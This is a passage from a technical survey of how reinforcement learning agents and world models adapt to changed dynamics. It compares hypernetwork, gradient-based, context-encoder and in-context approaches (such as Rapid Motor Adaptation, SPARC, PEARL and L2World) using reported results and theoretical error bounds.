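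The hypernetwork also receives the irrelevant entries, so its design does not guarantee that it will ignore them. Beukman and colleagues attribute the hypernetwork's robustness to keeping context separate from state. The test is severe because all the irrelevant values change at once, which would be unusual for measurements from a real robot.

The method depends on a correct context. With noisy context values, its performance fell to about the level of appended context. It tolerated scaling errors of a factor of two or three but not of several orders of magnitude, and it overfitted when the training range was narrow.

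*HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first weakness with an ensemble of hypernetworks, each of which receives the state and the physical parameters and generates a complete policy. The spread of the ensemble's value estimates indicates how uncertain they are, and training gives less weight to uncertain transitions. The method was tested on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic behaviour in space and time, and on steering a particle through a rotating flow. Training used exact measurements and parameters, while the tests added noise to the measurements and supplied wrong parameters. HypEMBER was more robust than established methods, which suggests that generated weights can tolerate small errors in the context. However, it still needs approximate values of the parameters as input.

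### Inferring which way the controls work

DMA*-SH, a method by Benad and colleagues, infers the context and is designed for changes that reverse or swap the effects of actions. Its encoder reads a window of recent transitions and outputs eight numbers. The encoder randomly blanks out parts of the window during training, and it normalises its input and output to keep their scale stable. A hypernetwork turns the eight numbers into the weights of one adapter, which reduces 256 features to 32 and expands them back to 256. The adapter has 16,384 weights, compared with 65,536 for a full layer of that width.

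The dynamics model, the policy and the action-value function, which estimates future reward, all use the same generated weights. The encoder and hypernetwork train only on the error in predicting the next state, not on errors from the policy or action-value function. A variant with a separate hypernetwork for each of the three networks learned more slowly and had lower returns.

Benad and colleagues tested the method on tasks in which one policy can work in every context, such as walking under varying gravity, and on tasks that require different policies, such as those with reversed or swapped controls. Each agent trained on 20 contexts. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are averages over the training contexts and new contexts inside and outside the training range.

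| Method | Context | One policy can suffice | Different policies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Recurrent agent (Amago) | held in memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Context appended to input | true | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | true | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Context appended to input | inferred | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Same, with masking and normalisation | inferred | 0.73 | 0.75 |
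| Shared hypernetwork (DMA*-SH) | inferred | 0.76 | 0.80 |

When contexts require different policies, having any information about the context matters much more than how it enters the network. Appending an inferred context raised the score from 0.41 to 0.72, while masking and normalisation added 0.03 and the shared hypernetwork another 0.05. On contexts outside the training range, DMA*-SH scored 11.5% higher than appending the true context and 4.6% higher than the Decision Adapter, which also received it. The recurrent agent, which had more parameters than the others, could identify reversed controls from memory alone.

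The shared hypernetwork achieved higher returns than the simpler versions, although its latent contained less information about the true context. In a task with varying mass and possibly reversed controls, the latent separated the two control directions but partly merged the different masses. This does little harm because the mass hardly affects the best policy there.

*Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that hypernetworks fail with the usual random starting weights, but that with a better initialisation they outperformed standard architectures with policies of the same size. In *PC3D* (2026), which concerns teams of cooperating agents rather than new dynamics, a hypernetwork that altered the policy's last layer did about as well as FiLM in one task and clearly worse in another. FiLM is a simpler method that only scales and shifts a layer's features according to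 the context. Benad and colleagues also warn that errors in the learned dynamics can spread to the policy through the shared weights.

### Generated low-rank updates to a world model

Generating all the weights of a large world model would require an enormous hypernetwork. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, generate a low-rank update instead. Their method, CLAW, replaces each weight matrix W₀ by

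W = W₀ + A B,

where A is tall and narrow and B is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 512 × 512 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together have 16,384 entries, 6% of the 262,144 in W₀.

At test time the agent first collects three episodes with random actions, which gives between 7.5 and 75 seconds of data. A small network embeds each transition, and the average embedding is processed further to identify the environment. The hypernetwork then generates A and B in pieces of 64 numbers. The world model and the hypernetwork are trained together across a family of environments, so that the base weights suit the updates.

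Palafox and Fridovich-Keil compared CLAW with models that took one gradient step per environment step, and with a reference model that received the true parameter as an input. CLAW performed nearly as well as the reference model in all four families they tested. On a walking robot with varying motor strength, the gradient steps made the models worse over time. When the models trained on the three fixed episodes for up to 10,000 steps, their performance eventually collapsed. The reference model also collapsed, even though it received the true parameter, which points to overfitting. Random actions also produce few of the states that a competent robot visits, which may make such data particularly easy to overfit.

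In another experiment, one model with a small base model of about 61,000 parameters had to control two different simulated robots. CLAW's return rose from 548 at rank 1 to 817 at rank 8 and 917 at rank 32, while FiLM scored 714 and appending the context embedding scored 556. CLAW needed about four times as many generated numbers as FiLM to match FiLM's return. In models of around five million parameters, the three methods performed equally well, because the network was large enough to represent both robots without any conditioning. The advantage of generated weights may therefore shrink as models grow.

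These results provide little evidence about generalisation to unseen dynamics. Only the walking robot's family varied a physical parameter; the others varied the goal, the running direction or the robot itself. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil state that CLAW learns to generate updates only for environments included in its pretraining. It adapts quickly to a familiar environment, but they did not show that it can produce a suitable update for a new one.

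### What adaptation costs at deployment

| Method | Extra computation during the test | Information about the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| GrBAL | one gradient step per action | last 16 or 32 transitions |
| Decision Adapter | one hypernetwork pass, reusable for the episode | true context |
| DMA*-SH | encoder and hypernetwork pass per action | recent transitions |
| CLAW | one hypernetwork pass, reusable while the data stay the same | three episodes of random actions |
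| Context as an extra input | none, or one encoder pass | true context or recent transitions |

A single gradient step adds little computation for an agent that plans. To choose each action in the cheetah experiments, GrBAL's planner evaluated 2,500 action sequences of 15 steps, which required 37,500 predictions. A gradient step on 32 transitions takes roughly as much computation as 100 predictions, or less than 0.3% of the planning. For a policy that needs only one forward pass per action, the same step would account for most of the computation.

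Hypernetworks shift most of the computational burden to training. With the same hardware and settings, DMA*-SH trained 79.2% more slowly than the version that appends the inferred context, and used 21.7% more memory. It trained 43.5% faster than the Decision Adapter, which has separate hypernetworks for the policy and the action-value function.

The larger difference between gradient methods and hypernetworks is in reliability. A gradient method can in principle fit dynamics unlike those of any training environment, but it can also overfit or damage what the model has already learned. A hypernetwork can't overfit to the test data through repeated training, but its output may be meaningless far from the training contexts. Recent work on large pretrained world models limits the damage by changing fewer weights. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) adds two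 small groups of weights and trains each for 25 steps after each of the first three episodes, using only prediction errors. In *AdaJEPA* (2026), one gradient step per transition recovered much of the planning performance lost when the dynamics changed.

Designers also have to decide how long the weight changes should last. GrBAL discards its update after every action, and *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) restores the pretrained weights after each task. In *JEPA-TTT* (2026), the dynamics change once and stay changed, so the model can keep its updates and accumulate evidence over many episodes. Keeping updates makes sense for a worn motor, but a robot that puts down a heavy load would still have weights adapted to carrying it.

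## Policies conditioned on context

A policy conditioned on context maps the current state and the context latent to an action in one forward pass, without having to predict the next state. The latent can be an extra input or can set some of the policy's weights through a hypernetwork. Because a forward pass takes little computation, a legged robot can adapt on a small onboard computer that could not run a planner.

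The encoder that produces the latent needs a training signal. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on prediction errors and then passed the latent to PPO. Other groups have used the simulator's true parameters, the latent of a policy that knows those parameters, the reward, or a measure of information. The signal largely determines what the latent contains, and therefore which changes in dynamics the policy can respond to.

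### Estimating the true parameters

In engineering, system identification means estimating a machine's physical parameters from its behaviour. The classical method fits a known equation to recorded motion, as the least-squares formula does for the cart's mass. In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) replaced the fitting with a neural network that estimates the parameters during the task, and called this online system identification.

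They trained two networks entirely in simulation. The universal policy π(s, c) receives the state and the true parameters c, such as masses and friction coefficients, which the simulator redraws at random during training. The identification network φ receives a short history of states and actions and outputs an estimate of c. It trains on history segments H_i recorded under known parameters c_i, with the loss

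Σ ‖φ(H_i) − c_i‖².

At test time the estimate replaces c at every step.

At first the combination did much worse than the universal policy with the true parameters. Yu and colleagues had recorded the training histories while the policy was receiving correct parameters, so φ was trained only on competent behaviour. When φ made an error in a test, the policy acted as if it were controlling a different robot. The resulting motion was unlike the training data, which made the next estimate worse. Yu and colleagues fixed this by letting the policy act on φ's estimates, labelling the recorded motion with the true parameters, and retraining φ on the old and new data together. After three to five rounds, the combination performed nearly as well as the policy with the true parameters.

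The tests covered four simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and throwing a block. Outside the training range, the policy unexpectedly did better with the estimated parameters than with the true ones. This is probably because φ, which produces the estimates, was trained only on values inside the range and tends to output similar ones. For example, a policy trained on carts of 1 to 4 kg has never received 8 kg as an input, but if φ estimates 4 kg, the policy acts as it would with the most similar cart from its training.

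Regression on true parameters can give misleading estimates when different parameters produce the same motion. Suppose a robot slides a box slowly across a table. The resistance is μmg, so a 0.4 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.6 resists with 2.35 N, and so does a 0.8 kg box with a coefficient of 0.3. If both are equally likely, the loss is smallest when φ outputs the average, 0.6 kg and 0.45. These values imply a resistance of 2.65 N, which is too high for both boxes. Evans and colleagues add that parameters are hard to identify well when a system has many of them and their true values are unavailable in training.

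### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trains a walking controller for a four-legged robot in two phases, both in simulation. It does not estimate the dynamics parameters directly.

In the first phase, a small network compresses 17 numbers that describe the environment, including friction, payload and motor strength, into a latent z of eight numbers. The base policy receives z, the robot's state and its previous action, and outputs target positions for the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains this network and the policy together, so z keeps the information that helps the robot walk. The reward grows with forward speed up to 0.35 m/s and falls with energy use, hard footfalls and slipping. When the full penalties applied from the start, the robot learned to stand still, so Kumar and colleagues raised them gradually.

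A real robot cannot measure the 17 numbers. In the second phase the base policy stays fixed, and a new network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. Its loss is ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate and z comes from the first phase. As in the work of Yu and colleagues, the robot acts on the module's estimates while it gathers training data. The module starts with random weights, so the data include many examples of poor walking.

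Estimating z instead of the parameters can remove the error in the box example. If two combinations of parameters require the same behaviour, the compressing network can give them the same z, so the module no longer has to distinguish them. However, the first phase does not enforce this, and z may also contain information that cannot be inferred from half a second of walking.

On the robot, the base policy runs 100 times a second and the module ten times a second. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that took the history directly as input. It produced an unnatural gait, did poorly in simulation and could run only ten times a second on the robot's computer.

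Their training let the context change within an episode, unlike most training described so far. The simulator redrew the parameters with probability 0.004 at each step, or about once every 250 steps, and with probability 0.01 in the tests. The test ranges were only slightly wider than the training ranges. For example, payloads went up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg.

The real terrains were a harder test because training had included no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. The robot walked on sand, mud, hiking trails, tall grass and a dirt pile without failure. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% of trials going down stairs on a hiking trail. It adapted in less than a second, whereas an earlier method for robot dogs needed four to eight minutes of data from each new environment.

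The base policy always trains with the exact z, so it never learns how to act while the estimate is still poor, for example by taking a cautious first step onto an unfamiliar surface.

### One policy for a hundred unseen cars

The two phases are also awkward in practice. Someone has to choose which version of the first-phase policy to freeze, and any further training of that policy means repeating the second phase. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) instead trained an expert policy that receives the true context and, at the same time, a history encoder that imitates the expert's latent. The deployed policy combines this encoder with layers copied regularly from the expert. It also chooses the actions during training, so its own mistakes appear in the data. The latent that the encoder imitates keeps changing as the expert learns.

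Grooten and colleagues tested SPARC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their properties were, trained on the most ordinary 80% and held out the rest. In the table, the first number for each track is the policy's lap time divided by that of the game's built-in driver, so lower is better. A car that fails to finish a lap counts as 2.0. The second number is the share of held-out cars that finished. The figures are averages over three training runs.

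| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 1.064, 95.2% | 1.175, 81.9% | 0.956, 100% |
| History as direct input | 1.083, 92.6% | 1.120, 86.7% | 0.955, 99.3% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 1.056, 97.1% | 1.300, 78.0% | 0.967, 100% |
| SPARC | 1.049, 98.1% | 1.120, 89.0% | 0.963, 100% |
| True context | 1.135, 90.9% | 1.118, 89.6% | 1.135, 85.3% |

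Among the policies without the true context, SPARC finished with the most cars overall, but it was not always faster. On Grand Valley, the average ratio excluding failed cars is about 1.03 for SPARC and 1.02 for the policy that sees only the current observation. SPARC leads there because it finished with more cars, some of which are probably slow ones that the other policy could not control. Its clear advantage over Rapid Motor Adaptation is on the Nürburgring, a 25 km track. Grooten and colleagues think an encoder trained to imitate one frozen expert can overfit to it, while SPARC's encoder imitates many versions of the expert.

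The policy with the true context was the fastest on every track with the training cars, but it was the worst on two tracks with the held-out cars. True values from outside the training range seem to have caused this, as in Yu and colleagues' tests. The policy also had no history, so it could not detect when a car behaved differently from its description. The context described only the car, so it did not reflect the change when the game's developers updated the physics. After that update, the policy failed to finish with about 10% of the held-out cars, compared with fewer than 5% for SPARC.

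In a more controlled test, one car's engine power and mass varied from 75% to 125% of normal in training and from 50% to 150% in testing. SPARC had the best average lap ratio, 0.991 against 0.996 for a policy given the true context and 1.000 for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and failed in only one setting. The results were mixed on simulated robots in unfamiliar wind. On HalfCheetah, SPARC's average return was 10,018, against 9,034 for Rapid Motor Adaptation and 7,821 for the policy given the true context. On Hopper, the policy given the true context had a clearly higher return, 1,710 against 1,348.

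### Learning the latent from reward

Many tasks have no simulator that can supply the true parameters, but every reinforcement learning task has a reward. PEARL (Rakelly et al., 2019) trains its encoder on the critic's errors in estimating future reward. The encoder reads recent transitions, including their rewards, and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the latent. This distribution is the product of one Gaussian factor per transition. If each of n factors has a standard deviation of 0.5, their product has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so its uncertainty shrinks at the same rate as that of the least-squares estimate of the cart's mass. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a fixed prior unless the transitions contain useful evidence.

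Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, object that treating transitions as separate factors discards information in their order. This objection applies when an effect spans several steps, such as a delay between a command and the movement. If the state is complete and the dynamics are fixed, the order adds no information about the dynamics beyond what the individual transitions provide.

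PEARL samples one latent from the distribution at the start of an episode and acts on it until the end. For the cart whose wiring may be reversed, a wrong sample makes the policy command a = 2x when it should command −2x. A cart that starts at x = 0.5 then reaches the end of the track, at x = 1, in about 0.35 s. PEARL infers the wiring direction from the failed episode, so the next episode goes well.

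An agent judged on its first episode should act on its uncertainty instead of guessing. In principle, it can keep a belief b(c), the probability of each context, and update it after every step:

b'(c) ∝ b(c) · p(s', r | s, a, c).

If the belief is treated as part of the state, the problem becomes an ordinary one of choosing actions to maximise expected return. An action that only gathers information then has value, because a sharper belief leads to higher rewards later. For the cart, the best policy is to give a small command, see which way the cart moves and then drive it to the centre.

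Exact beliefs are rarely computable, so VariBAD, by Zintgraf and colleagues, approximates them. At every step, a recurrent encoder outputs the mean and spread of a latent, and the policy receives both. During training, a second network predicts the rewards and next states of the whole episode from the latent, including those of future steps. This network is not needed after training. The policy thus learns from reward how to act on a belief whose content is determined by prediction. Because the policy trains with uncertain beliefs, it can learn to explore, which the fixed base policy of Rapid Motor Adaptation cannot.

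### How much a controller needs to know

Suppose the 1 kg and 4 kg carts have to travel as far as possible in 2 s. The best action is to push with the full 10 N whatever the mass, so a policy can act optimally even if its latent is always zero. A world model's latent must identify the cart, because one travels 20 m and the other 5 m. This takes one bit if the carts are equally common.

If the task changes to stopping just before a wall, the cart's mass matters, because a heavy cart has to brake earlier. An encoder trained only on the reward for distance may never have learned to infer the mass, and would then need retraining. A latent trained on prediction would still contain the mass, so only the policy would need retraining. The latent of Rapid Motor Adaptation has, in principle, the same limitation as the reward-trained encoder, because it contains what matters for walking at up to 0.35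 m/s and may lack what a jump requires.

Gu and colleagues turned this distinction into definitions. Let C be the context, O a window of recent experience and Z the latent computed from it. The latent is observation-sufficient if it keeps everything the window reveals about the context:

I(C; Z) = I(C; O),

where I is mutual information. It is weakly control-sufficient if some policy that sees only the state and Z earns as much as the best policy that sees C. Under a stronger condition, the best expected return from each state and action must also be the same given Z as given C. The constant latent for the two carts satisfies the weak condition but fails the strong one, because a critic that sees it can only predict the average distance, 12.5 m. Gu and colleagues prefer the strong condition, since such averages make the critic's training targets noisy and change whenever the mixture of contexts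 changes.

Keeping all the available information in a latent does not guarantee good control. In one example, an agent chooses once between two actions and earns +1 or −1 depending on its action and a hidden context, which a hint identifies correctly with probability p. A latent that records the hint keeps all the available information, but with p = 0.8 the best policy still earns only 0.6 on average, compared with 1 if the agent knew the context.

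Two of their theoretical claims are too strong. The first is that every strongly control-sufficient latent is observation-sufficient, but the proof assumes that different dynamics always lead to different values somewhere. This assumption fails if a cart carries a loose flag whose flutter depends on the weight of the cloth but affects neither the cart nor the reward. The values are then the same for every cloth, and only the predictions differ. The second claim is that a policy can match the best return if and only if the latent contains all the information about the context in a full trajectory. In the example of the two carts, a constant latent is enough to maximise distance, so this information is not necessary. The example with the hint shows that it is not sufficient either.

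Their algorithm, BCPO, trains an encoder on windows of ten steps with the loss

β · KL( q(z | o) ‖ N(0, I) ) − (an estimate of I(C; Z)).

The first term penalises any information in the latent, and the second encourages information about the context. It pulls together latents from the same context and pushes apart those from different contexts, so training requires knowing which windows share a context, but not the parameter values. The weight β rises during training, so the latent holds more information early on and less later. Soft actor-critic then trains the policy with z as an extra input. Its loss does not reach the encoder, so the encoder learns to identify the context rather than to earn reward.

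Gu and colleagues compared eight methods on CartPole and five simulated robots with varying mass. They scaled the masses (and CartPole's pole length) by factors of 0.75 to 2.0 in training and 0.5 to 2.5 in testing, so training covered more than half the test range. BCPO had the highest return on three of the six tasks. Its lead was clear on HalfCheetah (3,129 against 2,832 for the next best method) and Ant (1,965 against 1,741 for PEARL), but slight on Humanoid (2,106 against 2,080). Adding the ten-step history to the policy's input did best on CartPole (419 against 365) and Hopper (1,477 against 1,234), but this method returned only 102 on Ant, where the history adds more than 1,000 inputs.

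Gu and colleagues tested regression on the true parameters, a baseline they associate with Rapid Motor Adaptation, and it failed on every task. It scored 9.6 on CartPole, where every other method exceeded 240. They blame estimation errors that take the robot into states the estimator has not seen, a problem Yu and colleagues solved by retraining. Similar regression works in other studies, so the failure probably has more to do with this implementation than with the idea.

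### The policy decides what its history reveals

Retraining on the policy's own behaviour exposes the encoder to the kind of histories it will receive, but does not make them informative. Suppose a wheeled robot is on a floor with a friction coefficient of either 0.1 or 0.8, so its maximum deceleration is about 1 or 8 m/s². If the estimated coefficient is 0.1, the policy brakes at 0.8 m/s² and the robot takes 62.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. Briefly braking hard would show which floor the robot is on, but this gentle braking slows it identically on both, so the history never contradicts the estimate, even if the robot could have stopped in 6.4 m.

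Environment probing, which Zhou, Pinto and Gupta introduced in 2019, rewards a probing policy for trajectories that improve predictions of the environment's transitions. Probing takes time, however, and may reveal facts that the task does not require.

Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) took the opposite approach and trained the encoder on the policy's own loss, so that the latent describes whatever matters to the current behaviour. The same policy collects the training data for both, with no separate policy for gathering information. For the robot that always brakes gently, this training would not lead the encoder to represent friction. That is efficient if gentle braking is the best behaviour, but otherwise the policy has to discover hard braking through exploration before the encoder can learn to detect friction.

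### Three training signals on a real robot

Much of the evidence for context-conditioned policies comes from simulation, and few studies had compared the various training signals in one experiment. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one framework to train context encoders on the true parameters, on next-state prediction and on the policy's loss. Every encoder took an unordered set of transitions as input, and they trained every policy with soft actor-critic under domain randomisation.

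On a simulated pendulum, gravity, length and mass each ranged from 0.1 to 2 times the normal value in both training and testing, so this tested interpolation. With all three varying, the average return was −575 without context and −384 with the true values. Transformer encoders reached −420 when trained on the true parameters, −415 on next-state prediction and −382 on the policy's loss. Iannotta and colleagues conclude that no encoder beat the true values, and the difference between −382 and −384 is too small to count. Averaging the transitions worked much less well, and with next-state prediction it gave −596, worse than no context.

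How much context helped depended on the parameter. Knowing the length when only the length varied improved the return from −348 to −160, while knowing the mass improved it only from −175 to −148. Larger sets of transitions did not help. With a transformer trained on the true parameters, the return fell from −391 with 10 transitions to −432 with 30, probably because the policy had to act for longer before the set was full.

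In the second task, a Franka robot arm pushed a box to within 3 cm of a target. Training in simulation varied the box's mass and two friction coefficients, and a harder version also varied the box's centre of mass. The real-world tests used three surfaces and four differently filled boxes, with 60 trials for each policy. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Encoder trained on | Simulation | Real robot | Simulation, centre of mass varied | Real robot, centre of mass varied |
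|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| True parameters | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Next-state prediction | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Policy's loss | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

Next-state prediction was the only training signal that clearly helped in both versions. With a varying centre of mass, two of the three context-aware policies had lower average returns on the real robot than the policy without context (−541), although Iannotta and colleagues' abstract states that context-aware policies outperformed the others in all settings. The policy trained on the true parameters averaged −570, and the one trained on the policy's loss averaged −592. One of the latter's three training runs never learned the task, even in simulation, but the best run succeeded in 63% of real trials, more than any other policy.

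The weak result for true parameters fits the example of the two boxes that resist a slow push equally, although Iannotta and colleagues did not test this explanation. On the pendulum, the policy's loss was at least as good a signal as next-state prediction. The best choice therefore seems to depend on the task, but two tasks are too few to show how.

### Interaction as input to large robot policies

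Large pretrained robot policies can use history without a separate encoder. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands, and usually receives only the current observations. *In-Context World Modeling for Robotic Control* (2026) treats system identification as in-context learning. Before the task, the robot makes a few movements unrelated to it, and the model receives the record as input while its weights stay fixed. The record shows how the robot and camera respond to commands, whereas in-context examples usually demonstrate what to do. In simulation and on real robots, this policy did significantly better than standard models when the camera was in a new position.

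*Reflective VLA* (2026) measured the benefit of a similar idea on a real robot, giving the policy the consequences of its own actions as context. The training demonstrations covered ten camera positions, and the tests used five of these and five new ones, with 25 trials per condition. With the camera in a familiar position, context raised success only slightly, from 88% to 92% for placing an object in a box and from 68% to 72% for a small bowl. With the camera in a new position, the gains were too large to be chance, from 32% to 76% for the box and from 16% to 64% for the bowl.

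A new camera position changes how the scene looks but not how the robot moves, so it is a change of observation in Kirk and colleagues' terms. It is related to a change of dynamics because the same command now moves the gripper in a different direction across the image, and a policy can infer that direction from past commands and their results. Neither result shows that such a policy can cope with an unfamiliar mass or friction.

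A policy that sees its own recent actions can also learn to repeat them, since they are usually a good guess at the next one, without inferring anything about the robot. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes this failure in a policy that reads recent observations and actions from the current episode. Copying fails when the recent history is ambiguous or unusual, and the remedy was to sample the context at random during training.

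## Recognising a known environment or learning a new one

A frozen model can use an interaction history to improve its predictions in two ways. Its weights may already store the dynamics of a matching training environment, so that the history only has to identify it, or the model may learn the dynamics from the history itself. *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the first environment recognition and the second environment learning. The distinction matters most in an environment unlike any from training, because the model then has no matching environment to recognise.

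### Two formulas and a slippery floor

Let q be the query, meaning the current state and action, and let o' be the next observation. If the agent sees only part of the state, q also includes the last few observations and actions. Let C_T be a context of T earlier steps in the same environment, and E the set of training environments. Recognition predicts

p_ER(o' | q, C_T) = Σ_{e in E} p(e | q, C_T) · p_e(o' | q).

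The network's weights hold one model p_e for each training environment, and the context changes only how much each model counts. Learning predicts

p_EL(o' | q, C_T) = p(q, o' | C_T) / p(q | C_T).

In the simplest case, this is the fraction of q's occurrences in the context that were followed by o'. The formula does not include the training environments.

Suppose a robot tries to move forward one tile and either succeeds or slips and stays where it is. It trained equally often on a dry floor, where it succeeds with probability 0.99, and a wet floor, where it succeeds with probability 0.5. On the test floor, the probability is 0.8. After 16 successes in 20 attempts, the learning formula gives 16/20 = 0.8. Recognition gives 0.504, because four slips in 20 attempts are so improbable on the dry floor that the wet floor is 112 times as likely. Further attempts move the recognition estimate closer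 to 0.5.

Before the first attempt, recognition predicted 0.745, the average for the two floors, with an error of only 0.055. With a long context the error was 0.3, so more evidence made the prediction worse. The test value lies between the two training values, so pure recognition can fail at interpolation as well as extrapolation.

Recognition works better when the test floor is one of the training floors. After a single slip on the wet floor, recognition predicts 0.51, while the learning formula predicts 0. If the robot also practised turning on the wet floor, recognition can predict the outcome of a turn without any turns in the context, whereas the learning formula gives zero divided by zero.

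### What the error bounds say

Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of each mode in a new environment e₀. They assume that observations, states and actions are discrete, that both modes estimate the current state as well as possible, and that the context covers all pairs of states and actions uniformly. They measure error by the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. On the floor it is the difference between the two success probabilities. The bound for recognition is

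TV(p_ER, p_e₀) ≤ min{ α(|E| − 1)/(3√T) + min_e TV(p_e, p_e₀), max_e TV(p_e, p_e₀) }.

The first term is the identification error, which comes from confusing one training environment with another and shrinks as the context grows. The constant α is large when two environments agree almost everywhere but differ sharply in a few places, such as two mazes that differ by one wall. The second term is the best-matching error, the distance from the test environment to the closest training environment. It does not depend on T, so more context does not reduce it. The last term caps the total at the distance to the farthest training environment.

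For learning, with probability at least 1 − δ and a sufficiently long context,

TV(p_EL, p_e₀) ≤ √( 2 |O| |S| |A| log(4|O|/δ) ) / √T.

|O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. Four times as much context halves this bound, and nothing is left over in the limit. But the bound grows with the complexity of the environment, because the context has to contain evidence about every state and action.

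For a floor with one state, two actions and two outcomes, and with δ = 0.05, the learning bound is 0.64 after 100 steps and 0.064 after 10,000. The recognition bound is 0.22 after 100 steps and approaches 0.19, the distance to the dry floor. Recognition instead settles on the wet floor, with an error of 0.3, so the bound fails here. The proof treats the context as if it came from the best-matching environment, but a context from a third environment can favour a worse match. Recognition still keeps some error, but that error can be larger than the theorem states.

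### Why a network would learn at all

Wang and colleagues use the bounds to predict which mode training produces. On the training environments the best-matching error is about zero, so the recognition bound reduces to about α(|E| − 1)/(3√T). Adding environments raises only the recognition bound, and making them more complex raises only the learning bound, so they expect many simple environments to favour learning. In the floor example, the learning bound is lower when there are more than 20 training floors.

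This compares two upper bounds, and the actual errors may be far below either. It also needs the strong assumption, stated on Wang and colleagues' conference slides, that the model "chooses" the mode with the lower bound. The recognition bound grows in proportion to the number of environments because the proof adds up a worst case for each one, but when the environments are clearly distinct, the context needed to tell them apart grows only with the logarithm of their number. If the stored models and the weights p(e | q, C_T) are exact, no predictor can achieve a higher expected log-likelihood on the training environments than recognition, so the training loss alone does not favour learning.

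Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation based on simplicity. They trained transformers on mixtures of simple tasks, such as guessing the next ball drawn from an urn. The networks behaved either like a memorising predictor, which averages over the training tasks as recognition does, or like a generalising predictor, which averages over the whole family from which the tasks came:

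∫ p(w | context) f_w(next) dw,

where w is the unknown parameter of a task and f_w is the prediction for that value. Storing every task takes a more complex network than storing one rule for the family. Many networks therefore generalise first and drift towards memorising as training continues, because memorising gives the lower loss. The time before this change grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks.

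The generalising predictor can apply evidence from one state to others, whereas the counting formula needs separate evidence for each state. If a network has learned that a cart's change in speed is θFΔt, for example, one push at one speed is evidence about every speed. Wang and colleagues describe counting as the minimum that environment learning does. Dividing each of a cart-pole's four state variables into ten intervals gives 10,000 states, and with two actions the learning bound falls below 0.1 only after about 540 billion steps. A network that adapts to a new cart-pole within 200 steps must therefore be using something it learned about cart-poles in general.

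Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the competition between the two modes in a small discrete setting. Each training environment was a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving between ten states, and they varied the number of chains from 4 to 2,048. When they compared networks at the same point in training, error on unseen chains dropped abruptly at about 64 training chains, and above that number it was nearly the same as error on training chains. With 128 chains, further training raised the error on unseen chains again as the network shifted from counting to retrieving stored chains. A network four times as wide needed 1,024 chains before counting appeared.

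One of their results contradicts the prediction that low complexity favours learning. With only two states per chain, the networks kept retrieving stored chains even when there were 2,048 of them. A simple environment is easy both to learn from its history and to memorise, and the bounds capture only the ease of learning.

### Cart-poles: how many environments, and how varied

Wang and colleagues tested their predictions with L2World, a world model built for long contexts. In an ordinary transformer, each new step attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation per step grows with context length. L2World uses linear attention, which summarises the past in a fixed-size memory. An encoder compresses each image into a single vector, which loses some detail but allows contexts of up to 10,000 images.

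The cart-pole experiment varied gravity, the mass of the cart, and the mass and length of the pole. It used two ranges of values, one close to the standard task and a wider one around it. The training sets contained 1, 4, 16 or 8,000 environments. Each set held about 25.6 million steps, although the main text and the appendix give different trajectory counts for the two smallest sets. The tests used new trajectories from the four environments in the 4-environment set, and 256 new environments from each range.

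Context did not improve the predictions of the model trained on one environment when it was tested in others. The model trained on four environments predicted well in those four and much worse in unseen ones, as expected if it was recognising environments it had trained on. The model that predicted best in unseen environments was trained on 8,000 environments from both ranges. A model trained on 8,000 environments from the narrow range did about as well as one trained on 16 from both, so the variety of training environments mattered as well as their number.

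The 8,000-environment model outperformed the 4-environment model only after about ten steps of context. An early checkpoint of the 4-environment model was less accurate than the final version on the four training environments but considerably more accurate on unseen ones. This loss of generalisation with longer training matches the drift towards memorising in Park and colleagues' chains and resembles the compositional overfitting that Yan and colleagues found when they trained visual world models for longer.

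These results do not establish that the broad model learns in the strict sense. Spread over four parameters, 8,000 environments are about as dense as a grid with nine or ten values for each parameter, so almost any test cart-pole has a close neighbour in the training set. The error of the best match is therefore small, and recognition would predict nearly as well as learning. Park and colleagues tested for retrieval more directly by giving the network a sequence from an unseen chain and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to freshly drawn random ones, which would indicate retrieval. The broad model's test environments also lie inside its training ranges, so the cart-pole experiment provides little evidence about extrapolation.

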